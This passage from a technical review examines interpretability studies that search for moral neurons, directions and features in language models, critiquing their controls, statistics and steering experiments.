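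Repeating the test on random neurons, with their signs set in the same way, would show how much of the result is due to this procedure. Liga and Yu leave such controls for later work. Until someone runs them, the 100% figure is very weak evidence that the selected neurons are special.

"Flipped" probably means any shift in the margin above 0.039 logits, not a change in the model's verdict. If the model was evenly split between "acceptable" and "wrong", a shift of that size would raise the share for "acceptable" from 50% to 51%. Before steering, the model already favored the permissive words in 253 of the 284 pairs, so at most 31 could have changed from restrictive to permissive. Those 253 pairs are 89.1% of the total, which is also the flip rate for one neuron. This may be a coincidence, but anyone repeating the experiment should check that the code counts changes rather than permissive answers.

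Even the 20.1% success rate for whole layers is fragile. It was measured at a steering strength of 1.2, but the threshold for success came from neutral prompts steered at a strength of 1.0 or less. At 1.0, the success rate was only 3.5%. If shifts grow in proportion to strength, a threshold adjusted for a strength of 1.2 would be about 0.094, and the success rate would again be 3.5%. Liga and Yu also acknowledge that they chose the best strength using the same pairs on which they report the results.

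The neutral prompts also tested whether steering left unrelated text alone. In all 852 comparisons, the text was identical with and without steering. However, the code applied steering to neutral prompts only if a mask marked the last token as active, and the description doesn't make clear whether it did. The threshold of 0.078 suggests that steering did affect neutral prompts during calibration, but it may have been off when the texts were compared. Even if it was on, a shift of a tenth of a logit would rarely stop a model from completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A better check would measure the same margin on a non-moral sentence where "acceptable" is also a natural next word, such as "The sound quality of this recording is …".

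Finally, the "neurons" that the formulas select are coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, not hidden neurons. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 such coordinates per layer. The experiment may not have changed the output directly, because Liga and Yu write that they used forward pre-hooks for the neuron test, and a pre-hook on a feed-forward layer changes its input. Every hidden neuron in the layer depends on every input coordinate, so changing a single coordinate could alter all of their activations.

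Placing a hook at the wrong point can greatly change an ablation's results. Huang found existing code that was meant to ablate one attention head but acted after the layer had mixed the heads' outputs. The effects measured with this code had almost no correlation (0.06) with those from a corrected version, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

### What makes a set of neurons a circuit

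*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a small part of a model's network of components that is responsible for a particular behavior. The components can be neurons, attention heads or whole feed-forward layers, and the connections between them also matter. A list of neurons that affect moral verdicts is therefore not enough to identify a circuit. Researchers would also need to show, for example, that attention combines information from "kept" and "lost" at "wallet", that this activates the candidate neurons, and that later layers use the neurons' output to make "wrong" more likely.

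Besides necessity and sufficiency, Li and Subramani propose two more requirements. A circuit should be consistent, so that mostly the same components matter from one example of a task to the next. It should also be specific, so that ablating it harms its own task more than others. They measure necessity as

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

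If a model normally scores 90%, scores 88% without a random set of the same size and composition, and scores 43% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5.

One study tested circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition and multiple-choice science questions, but none were about morality. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers found the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect, and kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. When the components were neurons, the ones they kept made up only about 4% of a typical example's set, but ablating them harmed their own task far more than other tasks. Circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers were consistent across examples, but ablating one task's circuit harmed the other tasks about as much as its own.

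If moral judgments work similarly, a short list of neurons shared by many moral statements could have a real and specific effect and still omit most of the neurons that matter for any one statement. The list could also depend on the method. Li and Subramani found neuron circuits for the same task using two ways of estimating effects, and only 16% of the neurons found by either method were found by both.

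*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching the circuit restores the behavior, ablating it destroys the behavior, a simpler replacement preserves the behavior, and the effect holds on new examples. Schacht and Lanquillon's claim of "discrete sub-circuits" for moral outputs falls well short of that standard because it rests mainly on ablation.

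*Decoded but Unused* comes closer to testing this, though it changes attention heads instead of neurons. Mean-ablating ten heads removed 59% of the difference between verdicts on sympathetic and condemning versions of moral dilemmas, while ablating ten random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average. The researchers chose and tested the heads on the same 100 dilemmas, and they say their evidence is not enough to map the whole circuit.

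### Utilitarian and deontological pathways

*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) looked for places where a model chooses between two ethical theories: utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. It studied Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and Yi 1.5 6B Chat, which are all now old models.

They first used probes to find attention heads whose output predicted the labels in the utilitarian and deontological parts of the ETHICS dataset. They then looked for neurons related to each theory by comparing each neuron's u, one of its two lists of input weights, with the vector the model uses to score the first token of the theory's name. In Llama 2, a neuron counted as related to deontology if its match with "deontology" was at least half a standard deviation above the layer's average.

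If the neurons' scores follow a bell curve, 31% will pass this rule whatever word the researchers choose. In Llama 2, 30.6% passed for utilitarianism and 30.3% for deontology. The rule therefore ranks neurons by how well they match a word, and the number that pass is not evidence that the model has neurons for either theory.

A "branch point" is a layer where the two theories share attention heads but have different neurons. To favor utilitarianism, Yuan and colleagues took the neurons related only to deontology and recalculated their activations as if the shared heads had added nothing to the layer's input. This is more targeted than setting the activations to zero, because the neurons could still respond to the rest of the input.

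The models then judged 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and gave a reason for each judgment, beginning with "From a" and the name of one of the two theories. The table shows the average probability of "utilitarianism" as a share of the two names' combined probability.

| Model | No intervention | Favoring utilitarianism | Favoring deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 62% | 84% | 20% |
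| Vicuna 7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi 1.5 6B Chat | 58% | 89% | 16% |

In Llama 2 and Yi, the interventions had large effects in the intended directions. In Vicuna, the intervention meant to favor utilitarianism reduced how often the model named it by 20 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues call this a milder response, but it was the opposite of the intended effect.

The main difficulty is that the researchers selected neurons by their match with the first token of "deontology" and then measured success by the probability of that same token. The intervention could change which theory the model names without changing how it reasons. Raters agreed that the explanation fitted the named theory in 81% of a sample of Llama 2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's, but a model that has just written "From a deontology perspective" will usually go on to give a deontological explanation anyway.

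Another test avoided the names by asking Llama 2 to choose between never violating rights and maximizing welfare. Its choices closely followed the intended balance. This is better evidence of a change in moral preference, although the test used one fixed question. It also used a second method, which adds directions to the residual stream, so it doesn't show that the selected neurons were responsible.

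The experiment is also less localized than the term "branch point" suggests. Yuan and colleagues set the threshold so loosely that any difference between the two sets of neurons qualified a layer, and 25 of Llama 2's 32 layers did. The intervention affected about a fifth of the neurons in each of these layers, or very roughly 56,000 neurons. They report no comparison with changing the same number of random neurons. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but these dropped noticeably in Vicuna and Yi when a related method, which sets the balance between the theories, was set to strongly favor deontology.

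### A small transformer trained on moral dilemmas

If moral judgment depends on a small set of neurons, a tiny model that does nothing else seems a likely place to find them. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer with two layers and about 104,000 parameters on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The model's input is the number of each of 23 types of character, such as children, doctors, criminals and cats, on each side, rather than sentences. It predicted people's choices correctly 77% of the time.

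Goel and colleagues report that bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and preference for humans over animals mainly in the second. They measured this by multiplying the variation in each head's attention by the strength of its correlation with the bias. Because this measure relies on correlation, it doesn't show that either layer causes the bias.

The researchers intervened on neurons. First, they worked out how heavily the model weights each type of character, and used these weights to label which side of each dilemma should win. They then trained a mask to find neurons in the feed-forward part of the second layer that carry information about these labels. The mask kept 45 of 256 neurons, and a simple classifier using only their contribution to the residual stream recovered the labels with 95% accuracy.

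Ablating those 45 neurons reduced the model's agreement with the labels by only 1.2 percentage points, from about 92% to 91%. Always choosing the more common label would give 78% agreement, so the neurons accounted for only about 8% of the model's advantage over that strategy. Ablating 45 random neurons had almost no effect, which suggests that the small drop is real. The model apparently makes most of the same decisions without these neurons, even though they contain nearly all the information needed to predict those decisions.

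## Single neurons or patterns across many

The 45 neurons in Goel and colleagues' small transformer were probably dispensable because the rest of the network held the same information. Moral content may be spread out in large models too. It could appear as a shift across hundreds of neurons that is too small to notice in any one of them, in which case a search for individual moral neurons would miss it.

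### How weak signals add up

Suppose 400 neurons each respond more to moral statements than to immoral ones, by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. Each neuron alone is nearly useless for telling the two apart, because a random moral statement activates it more than a random immoral one only 53% of the time.

Scaling every neuron to have a standard deviation of 1 and summing all 400 gives a total gap between the averages of 400 × 0.1 = 40. If the neurons' noise is independent, their variances add up to 400, so the sum has a standard deviation of √400 = 20. The sum therefore separates the two kinds of statement by 40 / 20 = 2.0 standard deviations and ranks a random pair correctly 92% of the time.

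Real neurons share some of their noise, because many of them respond to the same words and topics. If the noise of every two neurons has a correlation of ρ, then n neurons with a separation of d each give

separation = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Neurons | Separation, independent noise | AUC, independent noise | Separation, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
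| 100 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 1,600 | 4.0 | 0.998 | 0.97 |

A correlation of just 0.01 between the neurons' noise more than halves the benefit of pooling 400 neurons, and adding more neurons can't raise the separation above 1.0. But if half the neurons respond more strongly to immoral statements and share the same noise as the rest, subtracting their summed activity from that of the other half cancels the noise and restores the separation to 2.0. The benefit of pooling therefore depends on how the neurons vary together, which scores for individual neurons don't measure.

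A neuron-by-neuron search would almost certainly miss this pattern. With COAI's 60% consistency threshold and 40 pairs, about 90 of the 400 neurons would pass, along with about 61,500 others by chance. With a Bonferroni correction, a search of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 5,400 statements of each kind to have a 50% chance of detecting any particular one of the 400 neurons.

Finding the right combination of neurons also takes data. Suppose the 400 neurons sit in a layer of 14,336 whose other neurons are pure noise. A researcher who weights each neuron by its average difference over 32 moral and 32 immoral statements would separate new moral statements from new immoral ones by only about 0.13 standard deviations. With 5,000 statements of each kind, the separation would be about 1.3. So when a direction learned from a few dozen pairs works well on new pairs, the signal is probably stronger,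 or spread across many more neurons, than in this example.

### A fair comparison between units

A single neuron is a special case of a direction, so a perfectly fitted direction can never separate statements worse than the best neuron does. What matters is how much better it does. A fair comparison would have four steps:

1. Divide the statements into one part for choosing units and fitting weights, one for setting the strength of interventions, and one for the final results. Keep statements with the same sentence frame together.
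2. In one feed-forward layer, find the best single neuron, the best groups of 5, 20 and 100 neurons, a direction that can use every neuron, and a similar range of sparse-autoencoder features.
3. Compare how well each separates the held-out moral and immoral statements.
4. Change each by an amount that moves the residual stream equally far, and compare the effects on the model's verdicts. Repeat this with random units of each kind.

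All the units should come from the same layer's activations, because a direction in the residual stream can also reflect attention and every earlier layer, which would give it an unfair advantage over a neuron. Giving the interventions equal lengths avoids one of the problems with Liga and Yu's comparison.

Here are made-up results for two models:

| Unit | Model A, AUC | Model A, shift in verdict (logits) | Model B, AUC | Model B, shift in verdict (logits) |
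|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neuron | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| Best 20 neurons | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Direction | 0.96 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| Ten features | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

A study that tested only directions would get the same result for model A, where looking for a moral neuron is a mistake, and model B, where one neuron does nearly everything the direction does. Finding a direction that works therefore doesn't rule out a few strong neurons. None of the studies of morality described so far compared all of these units.

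### Foundation directions in 14 models

Yu and colleagues conducted the broadest study of moral directions, using seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each was tested in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The texts were one-sentence scenes of misconduct based on the Moral Foundations Vignettes, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. They used GPT-5 mini to expand the collection to more than 200 scenes for each of five moral foundations and 216 breaches of social norms.

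They built each foundation's direction by contrasting its scenes with the social-norm scenes, a comparison between moral violations and breaches of convention that the four neuron searches left out. This contrast should largely cancel out a general response to disapproved behaviour, like neuron C's in the soup example, but it might not cancel out a response to how serious the behaviour is. In a survey, 39 people rated how wrong the moral scenes were but did not rate the social-norm scenes. Because every scene shows someone behaving badly, the directions distinguish kinds of misconduct rather than right from wrong.

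Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled with a moral foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the labeled posts lay further along the matching direction than the comparison posts, at least in the best layer. Learning to predict text therefore seems enough to produce some separation, without training to be a helpful assistant.

The separation is modest, though. Across the base models, the median AUC was 0.61 for authority, the easiest foundation to separate, and 0.56 for loyalty, the hardest. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because the researchers considered only layers where the difference had the expected sign and picked the one with the largest separation. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 33% of layers had the wrong sign. It is also unclear what the comparison posts were, since the paper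 describes them variously as posts without the foundation's label, non-moral posts and social-norm posts.

An AUC of 0.61 corresponds to a separation of about 0.4 standard deviations, which a single neuron could plausibly match. Yu and colleagues did not test individual neurons, so we can't tell from their results whether any neuron does.

Training to follow instructions changed the directions differently across model families. It increased the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. Candidate neurons found in a base model may therefore not carry over to the version people use.

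The directions for the loyalty and authority foundations were close together in all 14 models, while the direction for sanctity stood apart from the others in 12. Yu and colleagues see the separate directions as support for theories that divide morality into several domains rather than reduce it to harm. The closeness of loyalty and authority fits that conclusion less well. It also suggests that a neuron that appears to respond to loyalty will often respond to authority too, so researchers should test it on both.

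### Was sentiment under control?

For one sentiment check, reported in the appendix to the same study, the researchers scored the scenes with VADER, a program that rates tone from −1 to 1 using a list of rated words.

| Scenes | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Fairness | +0.04 | 0.31 |
| Loyalty | +0.21 | 0.31 |
| Authority | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| Sanctity | −0.03 | 0.21 |
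| Social norms | +0.01 | 0.13 |

The moral scenes are not consistently more negative than the social-norm scenes. Yu and colleagues conclude that a single negative-valence direction is unlikely to explain all the contrasts, which is reasonable if only the wording of the scenes is considered.

But sentiment could still contribute to individual directions. The loyalty scenes are about 0.8 standard deviations more positive than the social-norm scenes, and the authority scenes are about 1.0 more negative. Differences this large could affect the two directions in opposite ways. The scores for moral scenes also vary about twice as much, which is consistent with those scenes being more emotionally intense.

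VADER also measures only the tone of the wording, not valence, and the check covers only the texts. A stronger control would measure how far pleasant and unpleasant scenes without moral content lie along each direction.

### Steering with directions and with features

Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect answers by adding them to the residual stream while the models answered a moral questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5. They varied the strength ρ from −0.2 to 0.2, expressed as a fraction of the average length of the layer's activation vectors, so that strengths are comparable between models whose activations differ greatly in size.

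In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the matching score rose and fell almost linearly with ρ in at least one layer. The reported slope for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is 1.42, so steering at ρ = 0.2 would raise a score by about 0.28 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

The main results give the effect of each direction only on its own foundation's score, so a direction that made the model agree with any statement would pass this test too. In a more informative experiment, the researchers steered along the difference between care and authority and measured the effect on a separate questionnaire about values, after correcting for a general tendency to give high ratings. Six outcomes moved the way moral psychology predicts in 76% of 84 cases. Guessing would give 50%, but the six outcomes overlap, so they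 are not independent tests. A single question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

Yu and colleagues compared directions with features in four models for which sparse autoencoders already existed. For each foundation, they took the ten features whose directions were most similar to the foundation's direction, added them together and scaled the sum to length one. Steering with this sum had at least as large an effect as steering with the original direction in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation.

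Both interventions had the same length relative to the layer's activations, so this comparison is fairer than Liga and Yu's. But the sum of ten features is itself a direction, and the researchers chose the features for their similarity to the direction they were compared with. The researchers did not steer with ten random features or with any feature alone, so the result doesn't show that a single feature can shift a model's moral answers.

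The larger effects may also come with more disruption. At strengths of 0.2 and −0.2, the features lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's MMLU accuracy by about 3.4 points, while the foundation direction lowered it by at most 0.6 points.

The features' labels, which GPT-5.1 wrote and five people checked, also mix moral and nonmoral content. One care feature responds to graphic suffering, and its example is a text about maggots killing rabbits, which involves suffering but no wrongdoer. A feature assigned to fairness responds to the quality of evidence in studies, and one assigned to authority responds to job titles containing "assistant". Similarity to a moral direction evidently doesn't guarantee moral content. Ranking neurons by the same kind of similarity would probably produce a similar mixture.

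### What the foundations have in common

A neuron that responds to morality in general would have to respond to something that care, fairness, loyalty and the other moral foundations share. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson looked for such a shared element by comparing the directions of six probes, one per foundation. The directions would be nearly the same, with cosine similarities close to 1, if the model represented only "this is moral", and the similarities would be close to 0 if it represented six unrelated things.

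In a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, the moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for directions for the six non-moral properties, each of which had its own matched neutral sentences. So the moral directions share something that the similarly built non-moral directions do not.

If each foundation's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, a similarity of 0.26 means that the shared part makes up 26% of the direction's squared length. A neuron that followed only the shared part would respond to all six foundations but miss most of what identifies each one. The share depends on how the directions are calculated. In the first layer, the average similarity was 0.22 for directions from probes and 0.41 for directions from differences between averages.

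Reblitz-Richardson leaves open the possibility that the common part is emotional charge (affective salience) instead of morality. The six non-moral properties are a weak control for this because properties such as tense and number have little to do with each other, whereas cruelty, betrayal and desecration are all upsetting. If the directions for six kinds of emotional but non-moral text also had an average similarity of about 0.26, emotional charge could explain the common part.

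Other results from the study suggest that the foundations are not the main way the model organizes moral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered OLMo-2 7B's activations for these sentences without using the labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations, with a best agreement of 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes can still tell moral from neutral sentences within each foundation almost perfectly, so the activations contain this information, but larger differences between the sentences probably obscure it in the clustering. Neurons that vary strongly from one moral sentence to another may therefore respond to topic or wording.

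The directions also explain little about how models represent dilemmas. In one dilemma, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would take hours. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to tell such dilemmas from neutral text. At the probes' best layers, the directions of a dilemma's two foundations accounted for only about 12% of the squared length of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for pairs of unrelated foundations. Some of the remainder reflects the narrative style of the dilemmas. Even so, a care neuron found with simple sentences might explain very little of how a model handles a dilemma.

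Reblitz-Richardson also changed activations in OLMo-2 7B. Adding the direction for a moral foundation shifted the model toward text related to that foundation, and adding it more strongly increased the effect. Reblitz-Richardson did not compare these directions with random ones, and so treats the results as preliminary.

### Experts as a possible moral unit

Mixture-of-experts models have a unit larger than a neuron but smaller than a layer. They replace each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, each with 1,024 neurons, and uses eight of the 64 for each token. If training concentrated the processing of morality in one part of such a model, an expert would be an obvious candidate.

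In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe on each expert's output to distinguish moral from neutral sentences. Of the 1,024 probes, 1,020 were more than 75% accurate. In the best layer, every probe was at least 84% accurate. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no expert specializes in moral content, and found no sign of specialization at any of the 11 points examined during training.

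This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment bypassed the router and gave every expert in a layer the same input, which already contained the moral information. Almost any expert would pass some of that information on, perhaps even one with random weights. Testing experts with random weights would show how much of the accuracy comes from the input alone.

The router's behavior is more relevant, because a specialized expert should receive moral text more often. The largest difference in any expert's routing probability between moral and neutral sentences was 1.8 percentage points. Reblitz-Richardson calls this negligible, but whether it is depends on that expert's usual probability. The average across 64 experts is 1.6%, so a difference of 1.8 points could be a small change or more than a doubling.

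Neither result shows how many experts, if any, contain a moral neuron, because a probe on an expert's output can't distinguish between a signal from one strong neuron and a signal spread across all 1,024.

In the study, the feed-forward output varied 74 times less in OLMoE than in the dense OLMo-2 1B, which has no separate experts. The same absolute change would therefore disturb OLMoE far more, so researchers who compare neurons across the two designs by intervening on them should scale each change to the layer's normal activity.

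### The case for neurons

Many researchers who study circuits have treated neurons as a poor unit of analysis. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), for example, describes interpretable features as typically combining "extremely many neurons". If that applies to moral features, a list of the top ten neurons will miss most of the neurons involved.

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Much of the apparent gap between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features disappeared when they used a feed-forward layer's neurons instead of its output coordinates. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed most of the remaining gap.

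Their test is worth describing because it would work for moral verdicts too. They kept a small set of neurons running normally in Llama 3.1 8B, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form. Their score was

faithfulness = (chosen neurons only − no neurons) / (full model − no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons reproduce the full model's preference. The researchers also did the reverse, ablating only the chosen neurons, which should bring the score down to 0. About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, roughly as few as the number of features needed. The real number of neurons may be even smaller, because the count treats the same neuron at two tokens as two.

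Regardless of this result, neurons have the advantage of being parts of the model itself, so researchers don't have to train anything to find them. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a layer's activations, and the part it misses may matter. It can also split one concept into several features, or learn a specific feature that activates in place of a general one. A feature for harm might then fail to activate on a statement about a poisoning because a separate poison feature activates instead. Directions avoid this problem, but each depends on the statements used to build it. For example, a care direction built by contrast with social-norm breaches differs from one built by contrast with neutral sentences.

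There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to morality. Verb agreement has one right answer, which usually depends on a single noun, while a moral judgment can depend on motives, consequences and roles, and may need many more neurons. Even in a simple factual case, the neurons were hard to interpret. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with sizable effects and picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions, leaving the other 234 largely unexplained. They sorted the 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and steering five of the six changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role.

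How a model is trained may also affect how well its neurons match concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but greater sparsity made the models less capable. Ordinary models like Llama don't have this constraint, so a neuron selective for moral content in a weight-sparse model would not be strong evidence that Llama has one.

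The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Two hundred neurons are less than 0.05% of those in Llama 3.1 8B, so a circuit of that size is sparse, but it is still a pattern across many neurons. The 400 weak neurons in the pooling example would also count as sparse. A model's handling of morality could therefore depend on a tiny fraction of its neurons, even if no single one of them could be called "moral".

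### Tracing a direction back to neurons

There is a fairly direct way to find out whether a moral direction depends on a few neurons or on many. Because each layer of a Llama model adds its output to the residual stream, a text's score along a direction v is a sum of separate contributions:

v · x = token vector's part + attention's part + a₁(v · o₁) + a₂(v · o₂) + …

Here each a is a neuron's activation at that token, and each o is that neuron's output vector. The difference in a neuron's term between moral and immoral statements is that neuron's direct contribution to the difference in scores.

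Suppose the average difference between moral and immoral statements along a direction is 4.0. If one neuron contributes 2.4 of that, it is worth studying on its own. If the largest contribution is 0.02 and the next few hundred are about as large, no single neuron can account for the difference along that direction. The direction could separate the statements equally well in both cases.

Attention can copy what neurons added at earlier tokens, so the attention part of the score may include their indirect effects. For example, a neuron that responds to "betrayed" may influence the score at the full stop only through attention, and a researcher would have to trace the attention part back further to find it. A large contribution to the score also doesn't show that the model uses the direction to reach its verdicts. Testing that still requires an intervention.

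Yu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson don't report this breakdown for their directions. Both projects have published their code and data, and the calculation needs only a model's weights and recorded activations, so it would be an easy next step.
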